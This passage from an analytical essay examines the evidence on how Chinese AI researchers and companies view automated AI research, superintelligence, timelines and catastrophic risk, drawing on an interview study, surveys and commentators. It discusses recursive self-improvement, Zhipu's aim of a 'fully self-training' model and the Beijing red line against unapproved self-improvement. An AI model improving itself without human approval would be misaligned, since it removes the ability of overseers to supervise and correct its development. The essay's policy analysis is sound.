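Unlike signatures or survey answers, interviews can show why someone holds a view. The most relevant recent study, Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), provides little evidence about China. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

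The institutions named in the study are all Western: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Its definition of a frontier AI company covers only the first four and xAI, so staff at DeepSeek or Zhipu could not have counted as frontier researchers. Ten participants came through referrals and professional contacts, which tend to produce people who already know each other. Some participants may well have grown up or studied in China, but the interviews were anonymous, so nobody can tell which answers are theirs.

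Academic participants were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies, so Chinese professors may be a poor guide to opinion in Chinese companies. Participants also disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea. The Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement endorsed a red line against unapproved self-improvement, a firmer position than some leading Western researchers took.

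Evidence about opinion inside Chinese companies consists mostly of observers' impressions. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) suspects that these companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they are coming to take human-level general AI seriously but not superintelligence, which would far surpass any human. This is one person's reading, and Thibodeau expects that views could change quickly.

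If it is right, it could explain how someone might expect human-level AI soon without worrying much about extinction. The existing surveys can't test it, because the HLMI question does not cover what happens after machines match people, and Zeng and Sun's definition of Strong AI combines human-level AI with superintelligence.

But Thibodeau also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, as a very plain idea. Many Western researchers expect superintelligence to arrive this way. It is also close to what the first Beijing red line prohibits, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed that red line in 2024. A self-training model would not necessarily break the rule, because Zhipu's staff could still approve and supervise each step.

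Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), thinks Chinese companies believe in general AI and self-improvement more than most observers realize. He also suggests that these companies expect to borrow American companies' work on alignment and security. A lab with that plan might say little about catastrophic risk even if its researchers considered it serious.

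The surveys and the public record are reasonably consistent in showing that some leading Chinese scientists fear a catastrophe, but they are less consistent on timelines. Surveyed researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates for HLMI than others did, while Qian describes Chinese scientists as expecting a slower path through robots and the physical world. HLMI includes physical tasks, so people who expect robots to take a long time should give later dates for it.

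The two findings may describe different people, since the Asian survey group includes many researchers outside China. A researcher could also believe that general AI requires advances in robotics and still expect it early. China has a strong robotics industry, and a researcher who sees its progress up close may not expect working in the physical world to delay general AI much.
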